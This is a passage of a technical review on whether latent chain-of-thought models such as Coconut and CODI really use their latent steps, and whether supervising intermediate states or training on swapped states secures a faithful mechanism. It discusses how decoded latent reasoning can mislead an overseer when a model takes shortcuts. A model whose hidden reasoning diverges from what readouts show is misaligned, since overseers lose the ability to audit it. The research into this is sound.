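They describe a trade-off in which stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but also diversity. The GPT-2 result for CoLaR fits this well, but the Llama results don't, because CoLaR's answers were more varied than CODI's. Adding SIM-CoT's targets to CODI also slightly increased the variety in both models.

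It is also unclear how useful the lost diversity was, because a model that is simply unsure will also produce many different answers. With GPT-2, the modified Coconut produced at least one correct answer in 100 attempts on 69.1% of problems, but its most common answer was correct on only 39.4%. The number of distinct answers also fell from 28.4 after one latent step to 15.8 after five, whereas a search that kept every branch open should have accumulated more answers with each step.

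### Changing one sentence of the question

None of these tests checks whether the model follows the reasoning the puzzle requires. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this by changing one sentence so that the correct answer switched to the other option. In the example, "every terpus is a gerpus" could become "every terpus is a boompus". Eva would then be a boompus, and a model that followed the reasoning would change its answer.

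A search program checked that each edit made the old answer unreachable and the new one reachable. This worked for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. In the other 95, a second route to the original answer meant that no single edit was enough. Jin and colleagues then measured how often a model that had solved the original puzzle also solved the edited one:

response to edits = Pr(new answer on the edited puzzle | correct answer on the original)

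They applied this measure throughout Coconut's staged training. Over the second and third stages, GPT-2's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its response to edits fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. By then it solved 367 of the 405 originals. On the edited versions of those 367, it gave the new answer 104 times and the old one 240 times.

The final response was lower still, at 0.166, compared with 0.725 for a model that writes its steps. CODI reached 0.038 and had responded weakly from the start of training. A model trained to answer immediately scored 0.003.

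The puzzles offer two choices, so a model that guessed on the edited ones would score about 0.5. A score near zero means that the model keeps giving the original answer. The immediate-answer model got 80% of the original puzzles right, so it must have used some other cue that remains when one sentence changes. The model with written steps followed most of the same edits, so it seems less likely that the edits were simply unusual enough to confuse a model.

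The decline appeared in three GPT-2 runs with different random seeds, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 42.3 points over the same two stages.

### Did Coconut stop using its latent steps?

The replacement tests suggest that the latent steps never mattered much on this task, rather than that they once drove the answer and later stopped. At the end of the second stage, the model still followed about two-thirds of the edits, but replacing its latent states with noise of the same size changed only 6.5% of its answers. By the end of training, the same replacement changed none.

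Jin and colleagues also moved latent states between the original and edited versions of each puzzle. If the states contained the chain of reasoning, moving them should have transferred the answer too. Replacing all of them changed only 2 of 2,430 answers. The test included the period when the model was still following most edits.

At that point, the model had two latent steps and wrote out the rest, so its ability to follow the edits probably came mostly from the question and the remaining written steps. The third stage removed the last written step from three-step puzzles, and the response to the edits fell most on those puzzles. Delaying the third stage by six passes through the data also delayed the drop. The response stayed between 0.64 and 0.69, then fell to 0.44 as soon as the stage began.

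Removing text targets seems to have caused the loss, which makes it natural to give the latent states targets instead.

### Giving the latent positions a target

In this experiment, each latent state had to predict the first token of the concept that its missing step reaches. In the example, the targets are the first tokens of "jompus", "terpus" and "gerpus". The loss was

L = −[Σ log p(text token) + Σ log p(c_j | h_j)] / (|T| + m)

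where h_j is the latent state for step j, c_j is its target, |T| is the number of text tokens in the loss and m is the number of steps replaced. This is intermediate-state supervision with the model's own output layer as the readout. The targets were a little ambiguous, because 17% of them shared a first token with another concept in the same puzzle.

The researchers also tried replay, which mixed in examples from earlier stages that still had at least one written step. All the Coconut runs below started from the same partly trained GPT-2 and had six latent steps at the end.

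| Training | Accuracy on originals | Response to edits | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answers | 80.2% | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| Coconut | 89.6% | 0.10 | 9.0% |
| Coconut with latent targets | 95.6% | 0.30 | 28.3% |
| Coconut with replay | 91.7% | 0.09 | 8.5% |
| Coconut with both | 95.8% | 0.28 | 27.0% |
| Written steps | 75.6% | 0.725 | 54.8% |

The targets improved both accuracy and the response to edits, closing about a third of the gap to the model with written steps. This is the best evidence so far that supervising latent states changes what a network responds to, because the comparison keeps the model, data and schedule fixed. But the supervised model still gave the original puzzle's answer to most edited puzzles. The model with written steps solved both the original and edited versions almost twice as often, even though it had the lowest accuracy on the originals.

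Replay didn't help when the model's reasoning was fully latent, but it raised the response from 0.10 to 0.53 when the model was allowed to write its later steps. The model had kept the ability to follow a written chain but didn't transfer it to latent steps.

Jin and colleagues tested these training changes on one small model, GPT-2, and one task, ProsQA, and call them a proof of concept. They evaluated the supervised runs only on the edited puzzles. A model can follow an edit by attending to the question again, so the improvement from 0.10 to 0.30 doesn't prove that the supervised states produce the answer.

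### Tasks that need the latent steps

ProsQA may be an unusually poor test of latent reasoning. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) removed Coconut's latent steps from four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that at most 1.0% of ProsQA predictions changed.

Word problems give a different picture, especially when the model has to produce a number. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the same problems, one with two answer choices and the other with none. As training progressed, replacing the latent states with noise changed fewer answers on the two-choice version (from 31.6% down to 10.1%) but more on the open version (from 64.1% up to 87.4%). The percentages for the two versions aren't directly comparable, because a number can go wrong in many more ways than a choice between A and B, but the opposite trends are striking. The models also had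 different starting weights, so answer format may not be the only cause.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) found the same split between tasks. Coconut and CODI almost never needed their latent steps on logic puzzles but needed some of them on word problems.

However, a model can need the steps without benefiting much from them. The researchers also trained models that could answer immediately, write their steps or use latent steps, so that all three modes had the same training. On logic puzzles, latent reasoning and immediate answers scored within 0.4 points of each other. On word problems, latent reasoning was 5.9 points better in one of the four models, 0.9 points better in another and slightly worse in the other two. A model trained only to answer after latent steps may depend on them partly because it was never trained to answer immediately,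 even if similar training could have taught it to do so almost as well.

### Readable steps in models that shouldn't have them

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for the reasoning in the word-problem models. In one problem, Carmen finishes 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When the researchers applied the model's output layer to its latent states, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order.

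To do this at scale, they kept the ten highest-ranked tokens for each latent state and searched backwards from the answer for a complete chain of correct steps, treating numbers from the question as already available. They found a complete chain in 65–93% of correctly answered problems and 24–36% of incorrectly answered ones. When they searched for chains taken from other problems, they found them only 2–8% of the time, which suggests that the search rarely found chains by chance.

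They also changed numbers in the question. If Carmen finished 6 crosswords, for example, the decoded 30 should become 60. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could verify a full chain for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. This shows that the latent states depend on the question, but not that the answer depends on the latent states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their evidence is correlational.

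That caution matters because the same patterns also appear in a model without Coconut's feedback loop. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) built a control that follows Coconut's training schedule but uses learned placeholder tokens at the latent positions, rather than feeding hidden states back in as the next input. If the feedback loop were responsible for a pattern, this control shouldn't show it.

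Researchers had taken Coconut's latent states on ProsQA as evidence of a search, because the probability of the correct next concept rose from step to step while the uncertainty fell. The control showed the same pattern. The pattern reversed in another version that kept the feedback loop but mixed up the training stages.

On word problems, the researchers found correct intermediate values in the control's latent positions more often than in CODI's, although the control solved only 26.4% of problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI. A model trained only to write out its steps also showed some of CODI's step-by-step pattern when the researchers forced it to use latent positions.

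More decodable values did not mean more correct answers here. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' claim that decodability is a functional prerequisite for performance, and that training for it therefore keeps latent reasoning open to audit. Training for decodability can also change what a readout shows without changing the computation behind it.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Decoded steps may well describe the reasoning on word problems, where the models need their latent states. But decoding alone can't establish this, because it gives similar results for models that work differently.

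### Could removing a state activate a backup?

The removal tests are open to the objection mentioned earlier, that a network may switch to another route when it loses a state it normally uses.

The Coconut variant with mixed-up stages solved 30.8% of word problems with its latent steps and 39.1% without them. The higher score is close to the 41.9% of a model that writes out its steps. The variant's training had included fully written solutions, so without latent steps it probably went back to writing the steps out.

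Other latent steps may also compensate when one is removed. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent step at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models. On word problems, this typically changed 10–20% of answers in the more sensitive models. When Jin and colleagues replaced every latent state in theirs, 87% of answers changed. The two experiments used different models and replacements, but a gap that large suggests some redundancy.

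Li and colleagues also traced how a change at one step affects later ones. In models with written steps, the effect mostly passed from each step to the next. In latent models, it often skipped steps, sometimes going straight from an early one to the last. Using a loss that assigns one step of the reference trajectory to each latent state means assuming that each state mainly affects the next, which may not be true of the network.

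To get around the problem of backups, researchers can insert a state instead of removing one. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on a different question, inserted some of the saved states, and measured how far the output moved back towards the first question's answer:

recovery = 1 − KL(with inserted states) / KL(without them)

KL measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those it gave for the first question. Recovery is 1 if the inserted states fully restored the original output and 0 if they had no effect.

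On word problems, inserting all the latent states at once restored much of the original output in Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the input came from the wrong question. Inserting a single latent state restored much less. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that transplanted latent steps push a model towards the donor question's answer, and that the early steps matter most. So removing latent steps probably understates how much they contribute to solving these problems.

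On ProsQA, inserting latent states recovered nothing. Together with the 2 changed answers in 2,430, this makes a hidden dependence on the latent states unlikely for that task. Aswal and colleagues could change ProsQA answers by amplifying the directions in Coconut's latent states to which its loss was most sensitive. Amplifying random directions had less effect. They take this as evidence that a latent step's influence is a matter of degree. But they had to amplify the directions heavily, by up to 100 times, so the result is better evidence that the later computation can respond to these states than that it normally does.

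An insertion test also has a weakness, because the network can still read the second question and recompute the answer from it. For an overseer, though, a network that overrides its latent steps this way isn't much better than one that ignores them, because in both cases the readout could be wrong while the answer stayed the same.

### Dependence is easier to create than faithfulness

Training can force a network to depend on its latent steps without giving those steps targets. In another ProsQA experiment, Cui and colleagues combined their modified Coconut schedule with a loss that, in the early stages, covered only the next reasoning step, not the final answer. Accuracy under noise dropped from 97.8% to 4.4%, while accuracy without noise fell only from 97.8% to 93.6%. Neither the schedule nor the loss had much effect by itself.

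They regard this as a fix for the shortcut. It may be, but 4.4% is again far below guessing, so the noise probably stopped the model from giving either of the two answers. Aswal and colleagues point out that making a model depend more on its latent steps doesn't show that those steps carry out faithful reasoning. A network that stored the finished answer in its first latent state and read it back later would lose as much accuracy in every removal test as one that worked through the chain.

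A more specific intervention could tell these networks apart. In Carmen's problem, a researcher could edit the latent state so that it decodes to 31 instead of 30, then see whether the answer changes from 70 to 71. None of these experiments applies a test this specific to a supervised latent state.

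## Do matched dynamics guarantee a matched mechanism?

Matched dynamics do not guarantee a matched mechanism, at least when the match covers only a limited set of inputs. A network can pass through the right states on every training problem and still behave differently from its reference when a new input or a deliberate edit puts it in an unfamiliar state. This can happen even if every number in its hidden state matches on the training problems, so the problem is different from a readout recovering something the network doesn't use.

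### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

When people say that a network "works the same way" as its reference, they could mean any of five things.

| Claim | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | The final outputs | The states on the way |
| Same decoded states | What a readout recovers at each step | How each state leads to the next |
| Same transition rule on visited states | The next state, from every state reached in the tested runs | What happens from any other state |
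| Same transition rule everywhere | The next state, from any state at all | How the network carries out each step |
| Same circuit within each step | The components and connections that compute the step | Nothing that matters here |

Networks that give the same answers can have very different dynamics. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained on a task with a penalty for resembling the usual solution. These networks developed solutions with oscillating activity, which the usual one lacks. Similarly, McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that, in scientific models, many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data.

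Two equations say what it means for a network to follow the reference's rule:

R(F(h, x)) = f(R(h), x)

G(h) = g(R(h))

F is the network's transition rule, f is the reference's, and R is the readout. G computes the network's answer from its final hidden state, and g computes the reference's answer from its final state. Under the first equation, taking the network's step and then applying the readout gives the same result as applying the readout and then taking the reference's step. In the running example, if the next multiplier is 7, a hidden state that reads out as 3 must become one that reads out as 2. Under the second equation, the network's answer depends only on what the readout recovers.

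If both equations hold for a set of hidden states that the network never leaves, the network gives the reference's answer from any starting state in that set. Zero training error on both the answers and the intermediate states guarantees only that the first equation holds at the states visited in training and the second at the final states of those runs.

### Two computations side by side

In the odd-and-even network described earlier, part a of the hidden state followed the reference and satisfied the readout, while part b produced the answer.

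Part b could equally hold a table of memorised answers, or any other method that gets the training answers right, and both losses would still reach zero. So if the network has room for both computations, intermediate-state supervision can't strictly rule out any method of answering that outcome-only training allows.

The first equation can hold here for every hidden state, even on inputs unlike the training data. But the second fails because the answer comes from b.

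One remedy is to compute the answer from the readout's output alone, which makes the second equation true by design. The sorting network that rounds its states to four bits after every step does something close to this.

### A direction that training never visits

Matching the entire hidden state rules out that construction but leaves another problem. Suppose two networks each have a hidden state with two entries, and each multiplies both entries by fixed numbers at every step:

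A = diag(0.9, 0.5)

B = diag(0.9, 1.5)

Network A multiplies the first entry by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, while B uses 0.9 and 1.5. If every training run starts with a second entry of 0, the networks match exactly. From (10, 0), both go to (9, 0), (8.1, 0) and (7.29, 0). Now add the nudge (0, 1) to the state and follow the second entry:

| Steps after the nudge | Second entry in A | Second entry in B |
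|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

The nudge fades in A and grows in B. Training longer on states of the form (x, 0), even with exact targets for both entries, can't turn B into A, because the 1.5 is always multiplied by zero and gets no gradient. Training has to include at least one state whose second entry isn't zero.

Trained networks can differ in this way too. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* compares a handcrafted network with a trained recurrent one on a task where two paths are almost equally good. Both settled into a state representing the better path, and weak nudges didn't dislodge them. A strong nudge moved both to the other path. After the nudge ended, the handcrafted network stayed on that path, but the trained one returned to the better path.

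The breadth-first-search networks that failed on unusually dense graphs had a related problem, because those graphs pushed their hidden states outside the normal range.

### Units that nobody recorded

A third way to get a false match is to observe only some of the units. Suppose a researcher records one unit, x, that stays at 1 for several steps. It may be feeding itself:

x(t+1) = x(t)

Suppose a recorded unit, x, holds 1 at every step. It may be feeding its own value back to itself, or it may be at the front of a queue of unrecorded units that all hold 1 and pass their values forward at each step. The recordings are identical until the queue runs out. But if the researcher sets x to 0, the self-feeding unit stays at 0, while the queue restores the 1 on the next step.

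*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) showed that this can cause standard methods for modelling brain activity to identify the wrong mechanism. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two networks that keep a running total of an input signal. One was a *line attractor*, which has a line of states where activity stays constant without input. The other passed the signal along a chain of activity patterns, none of which sustained itself.

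They fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to recordings of 5% of each network's neurons. The fits were excellent, but both models were line attractors. The usual score for a line attractor is

log₂(slowest time constant / second-slowest time constant)

and anything above 1 counts. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern of activity faded at least 64 times more slowly than the next. The real chain had no such pattern.

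In these networks, a pattern's time constant is τ / |1 − λ|, where τ is the time constant of a single unit and λ, an eigenvalue, measures how strongly the pattern feeds back on itself. With λ = 0.99, the time constant is 100τ. The chain has λ = 0 throughout and gets its long memory from having many links. A small model has too few units for a long chain, so it has few ways to fit the data other than using a λ near 1.

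Qian and colleagues also proved that the fitted model approaches a short chain whose first unit feeds itself with a weight of 1 as the real chain gets longer and the number of recorded units stays the same. This self-connection stands in for all the missing units upstream.

Fitted models recovered true line attractors even with 5% of the neurons. But fitting the chain also produces a line attractor, so finding one in a fitted model is only weak evidence of one in the brain. In nonlinear networks, all four fitting methods tested got the long-run behaviour wrong, and many produced repeating cycles that the original network didn't have. Adding hidden units to the fitted model to account for the missing neurons didn't solve the problem.

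Recording every unit is enough to identify the mechanism of a linear network, given unlimited data and random noise that pushes activity in all directions, including otherwise neglected ones like the second entry in A and B.

Training a network on brain recordings can still improve its performance, but it is poor evidence that the network works the way the brain does. The problem is less serious when the recordings come from an artificial network, because researchers can record every unit.

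### Full recordings and known wiring

Complete recordings may not be enough if they cover too few situations. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulation of the zebrafish brain circuit that turns visual motion into swimming. They recorded all 36 units they wanted to model, along with the exact sensory input, under three patterns of motion and held back a fourth for testing.

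A search guided by a language model then wrote and refined programs to predict the activity. The best program's error on familiar patterns was nearly ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the new pattern. In the real circuit, one layer takes its input from an earlier layer and has no internal connections. The program largely left out that input and instead had units within the layer drive one another, which the researchers describe as substituting internal memory for sensory processing.

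They then reran the search with information about which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search recovered the correct pattern of signs and relative strengths. Its error was over 30 times smaller than before for the connections and over five times smaller for the response to a disturbance. It also did much better on the new pattern.

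This is encouraging, because a diagram showing only which connections exist is much easier to get than the strength of every connection. However, the circuit is small and simulated. The search also received hints about the order of the layers and the role of each input, so the wiring diagram may not fully explain the result. The neural sorting network that generalised so well had a comparable advantage, since its designers connected each element only to its neighbours.

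The study also shows that ranking models by prediction error alone can lead to rejecting the correct one. Without sensory input, the true circuit predicted activity worse than a method that just repeats the recent average, because the circuit's activity decayed to rest while the real activity continued.

### Differences that don't matter

Networks with the same mechanism can also have different hidden states. Suppose a third network stores the two entries of A in the opposite order and uses the rule diag(0.5, 0.9). Swapping the entries turns every run of one network into a run of the other, including runs that follow a nudge.

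Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, use the standard definition of this kind of match, called *topological conjugacy*. Two rules f and g match if there is a relabelling φ such that

φ(f(s)) = g(φ(s)) for every state s

The relabelling has to be continuous and reversible. For a network that receives inputs, the same relabelling must work for all of them.

No continuous relabelling can turn A into B, because every run of A settles towards (0, 0), while any run of B with a nonzero second entry grows without limit. The recorded unit that feeds itself and the one at the front of a queue also differ in more than their labels, because they respond differently to the same edit.

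### Right gates, wrong dynamics

The clearest demonstration that decoded states can be right while the dynamics are wrong comes from a model of a nerve cell. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952, three hidden variables called gates, n, m and h, control the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. Each moves towards a level set by the voltage V. For m, the equation is

dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ_m(V)

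where m∞ is that level and τ_m is the time constant, which is short when m changes quickly.

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained networks to predict a simulated cell's current and voltage without showing them the gates. They then froze each network and fitted a readout that recovers the gates from the network's hidden state and the voltage. They calculated how fast the decoded gates would change under the network's own transition rule, and compared these rates with those given by the true equations.

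The table shows results for m when the experimenter sets the voltage. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average.

| Hidden variables | m, from voltage alone | m, from voltage and hidden state | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The voltage alone gives a high score. Adding the hidden state removes 67–77% of the remaining error, but the rates of change are still mostly wrong at the same points.

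A change of coordinates alone can't explain this. When Zang and colleagues applied known reversible transformations to the true gates and repeated the procedure, the rate of change of m scored 0.995 with one transformation and 0.970 with another.

Decoded values can be accurate even when the changes between them are not, if those changes are small. Suppose m rises from 0.500 to 0.504, but the decoded value falls from 0.503 to 0.501. Each decoded value is within 0.003 of the truth, yet the change is in the wrong direction. The results of a direct test were similar. The test compared the network's value after 0.1 milliseconds with the exact value, starting both from the same decoded value. The R² was at least 0.998 for the values, but for the changes it was only 0.14 for the three-variable network and 0.34 for the best of three other architectures.

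Decoding errors affect fast variables most, because the error in the rate of change includes the decoding error divided by the time constant. A decoding error of 0.01 adds 0.1 per millisecond if the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, but only 0.002 if it is 5 milliseconds. The slower gates scored much higher, at 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h in the three-variable network. The fast gate, m, stays close to the level set by the voltage most of the time, so a network can probably predict the current fairly well without learning exactly how m reaches that level.

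The researchers also tried fitting the readout to both the gate values and their rates of change. With equal weight on each, the relative error in the rates fell to 0.93–0.97, only slightly below the error of 1 from always predicting no change. Gate accuracy fell by four to eight points, and none of the settings they tried did well on both.

Two other networks in the study each decoded the gates with an R² of 0.74 under new kinds of stimulation. But when the experimenter set the voltage, the network whose transition rule included that voltage as an input scored 0.63 on rates of change, while the one that left it out scored −0.12.

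None of these networks was trained on the gates, so the study doesn't show that intermediate-state supervision fails. If a network matched exact targets at every step, the changes between steps would be exact too. In the running example, the states are whole numbers, so a network that gets 3, 2 and 1 right also gets each change right.

With continuous quantities, training always leaves small errors, and a loss on the values barely penalises a wrong change smaller than those errors. In the example with m, the squared errors are at most 0.000009. Anyone supervising such quantities should therefore consider adding a loss on the changes, and should at least test the changes separately. Even a perfect match on both values and changes would cover only the states visited in training.

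### Can a similarity score settle it?

Researchers would like a single number for how similar two networks' dynamics are. Measures such as CKA, described earlier, compare only the shapes that trajectories trace out. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA), which compares how states change over time. The method of Ostrow and colleagues has four steps:

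1. Record trajectories from both networks.
2. Expand each recorded state into a longer vector, usually by adding earlier states.
3. Fit a matrix to each network that predicts its next vector from the current one.
4. Rotate or reflect one matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measure the remaining distance.

The distance is

d = min over Q of ‖M₁ − Q M₂ Q⁻¹‖

where M₁ and M₂ are the fitted matrices and Q is any rotation or reflection. Applying this formula directly to the two-entry networks, without the expansion step, shows what can go wrong.

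| Comparison | Same dynamics? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, and A storing (y, x) | Yes | 0 |
| A, and A storing (x + y, y) | Yes | 0.31 |
| A and B, using their full rules | No | 0.72 |
| A and B, fitted to runs where the second entry is 0 | No | 0 |

The second row gives a positive distance for a harmless change of coordinates, because turning (x, y) into (x + y, y) is neither a rotation nor a reflection. In the last row, the distance between two different rules is zero because the difference between them does not appear in the recordings.

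Godara and colleagues show that the method has a further weakness, because some rotations that make the matrices agree don't correspond to any relabelling of the states. They conclude that neither a small nor a large distance is clear evidence about the dynamics. In one test, they relabelled a simple shrinking system in increasingly distorted ways, and the scaled DSA distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 although the dynamics never changed.

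Their alternative considers only matches that come from actual relabellings, and its distance stayed below about 0.08. But it needs a list of candidate relabellings, which in these tests always included the right one. Nobody has such a list for the hidden states of a language model. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) describes a method that learns a flexible relabelling from the dynamics, which may be more practical.

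DSA still seems better than purely geometric measures. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on different numbers of a larger task's subtasks. The more subtasks a network had learned, the more its dynamics should have resembled those of a network trained on the whole task. Of the three measures they compared, only DSA showed this.

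Two networks can also look alike just because they respond to the same input. InputDSA, a newer version of DSA, addresses this by fitting one matrix for the network's own dynamics and another for the effect of its inputs (*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, 2026). It doesn't help with states that never appear in the recordings, and it may not help with unrecorded units. Qian and colleagues found that adding earlier states to the recordings, as DSA does, didn't appear to distinguish their line attractor from their chain.

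### What would be enough?

If the two equations hold for every state the network can reach or be pushed into, the network follows the reference's transition rule. In small tasks, researchers can check every combination of reference state and input. There are only 2,450 combinations when M = 50 and the multipliers run from 1 to 49.

Many hidden states can decode to the same number but lead to different next states, as with the "aged" states in looped transformers. A thorough test would therefore have to try many hidden states for each number, and no finite list covers them all.

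Knowing the form of the rule reduces the number of tests needed. If a rule is linear, its effect on (1, 0) and (0, 1) determines its effect on every two-entry state, so a single nudge is enough to tell A from B. Determining a linear rule for GPT-2's 768-entry hidden states would take 768 independent test states. Real networks aren't linear, so these tests can provide evidence but not proof. The evidence is stronger if the edits resemble the disturbances the network will face. Researchers can run such edits on a finished network or, in *interchange intervention training*, make them part of training.

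Varied starting points also help match the mechanism. Yu and Huang (2025), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, trained one recurrent network to predict the next step of another with the same design, using 100 runs from random starting states and observing all 200 units. The trained network recovered the other's connections almost exactly.

But when the original network was chaotic, the tiny remaining errors grew until the two networks' trajectories no longer matched. The time before this happens is roughly

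T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε)

where ε is the error after the first step, δ is the largest acceptable error and λ here is the rate at which errors grow. Making the first error ten times smaller adds only 2.3/λ to the time. A mismatch late in a long run is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism, and comparing single steps from many different states is more informative.

Two networks can follow exactly the same transition rule but compute it differently. When the multiplier is 3 and M is 10, the rule maps the states 0 through 9 to 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5 and 8, respectively. One network could multiply and add, while another could look up the result in a stored table. We couldn't tell them apart by testing the next state on these inputs. *CORNN* (2023) gives an example from brain modelling. A network fitted to partial recordings correctly predicted the response to a new disturbance, even though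 its connections didn't match those of the original network well.

The transition rule is enough to predict what an unchanged network will do. The circuit matters more to someone who plans to retrain the network or remove parts of it, because the same change could affect a multiplier and a lookup table very differently.

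## Can training on interventions secure the mechanism?

Training on interventions can make a network use its intermediate states in the intended way, which a loss on readouts can't guarantee. But this is assured only for the interventions made in training, and someone has to supply the correct procedure in advance. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, called *interchange intervention training*. It adds to the loss the kind of swaps of intermediate states that researchers use to test finished networks.

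### Learning from swapped states

The method needs a *causal model*, a procedure with known variables and known rules connecting them. The running example is one. Training then goes like this:

1. Choose a variable V in the causal model, such as the state after the first multiplication.
2. Align it with part of the network's hidden state, h_V.
3. Run the network on a *source* input and save h_V.
4. Run it on a *base* input, but replace h_V with the saved value.
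5. Make the same replacement in the causal model, and train the network to give the causal model's answer.

The loss is

L_swap = Σ ℓ( N(b; h_V ← h_V(s)), C(b; V ← V(s)) ), summed over pairs of base b and source s

where N is the network's answer, C is the causal model's and ℓ measures the difference. Researchers normally add this to the ordinary loss on the answer.

Take the running example with M = 11, and give the source different multipliers after the first step.

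| Run | Multipliers | State 1 | State 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, start 4 | 3, 7, 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Source, start 5 | 3, 2, 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with the source's first state | 3, 7, 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The target is 5, which differs from both runs' own answers. If the source had also used 3, 7, 5, the target would have matched the source's answer, and a network that worked out the whole answer in its first step could have passed by copying that answer across.

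The loss specifies only what must happen after the swap, not which vector should represent 5, and there is no readout. The odd-and-even network described earlier would fail, because swapping the part that holds the full number should sometimes change the answer, and in that network it never does.

A network can also fail in subtler ways. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network computes whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1. Its hidden units hold 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.05a + 0.5b, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. It is correct on all four possible inputs. But if the base is (1, 1) and the first unit's value is taken from the source (1, 0), the network outputs "false" when it should output "true". The first unit is meant to carry only a, which is 1 in both cases, but it also depends slightly on b, so the total drops to 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00. The network was correct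 after 81.25% of all possible swaps, and a single training update on one failed swap raised this to 100%.

If every swap gives the same answer in the network and the causal model, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger and colleagues prove that zero loss implies this, because the loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so it is zero only if every term is. The guarantee therefore covers only the variables and pairs of inputs in the sum.

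### Distinctions that the answer discards

With M = 10, a base run that starts at 4 has the states 3, 2 and 1. A source run that starts at 6 has a first state of 9. If we replace the base run's first state with 9, the next state is 4, because 9 × 7 + 1 = 64. The answer is then 1, because 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is the same answer as without the swap. A network that records only "odd" for both 3 and 9 gets this swap right, so the loss on it can't train the network to distinguish them.

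Different multipliers can enforce the distinction between 3 and 9. If the last multiplier is 3 instead of 5, the base run ends at 7 and the swapped run ends at 3. A swap enforces a distinction only if some continuation in training makes the answer depend on it. Without such a continuation, a readout loss could still make the network represent the difference between 3 and 9, but could not make the network use it.

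Swaps also can't reach every hidden state, although they can create combinations that no single input produces, which is an advantage over matching ordinary trajectories. The two networks described earlier behaved identically until a nudge made the second entry of the hidden state non-zero. If that entry is 0 in every training run, it is still 0 after any swap between those runs, so interchange intervention training would give both networks the same loss.

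### Results on three tasks

Geiger and colleagues compared their method with what they call multi-task training, which adds linear readouts to the aligned states and trains them together with the network. This is intermediate-state supervision, so the experiments compare supervising the information in a state with supervising that state's effect on the network's output.

In the first task, an image contains four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0–3 means top right, 4–6 bottom left and 7–9 bottom right. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test used the missing combinations.

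| Training | Correct on new combinations | Correct after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Readout loss | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra images with swapped quadrants | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Hidden-state swaps | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Hidden-state swaps and readout loss | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Swaps within the same quadrant only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows that much of the gap between readouts and swaps came from giving the network the information that all the quadrants work alike. The successful version of the swaps also moved states between quadrants, so it could put a 2 from the bottom left into the top right, where the training images never had one. Without these moves, the method failed almost completely. Simply cutting and pasting images achieved most of the same gain.

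The second task was to follow commands in a grid, such as walking to a small yellow square. The figures are the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three runs.

| Training | New colour and shape | New size and shape | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Readout loss | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Swaps | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
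| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Swaps alone clearly beat readouts on only one of the four tests, but combining the two worked best on all four. This makes sense because a readout directly trains what a state contains, while a swap trains the rest of the network to depend on that state. The longer routes had 11 to 13 actions, versus at most 10 in training, and even the best model got about three-quarters of them wrong.

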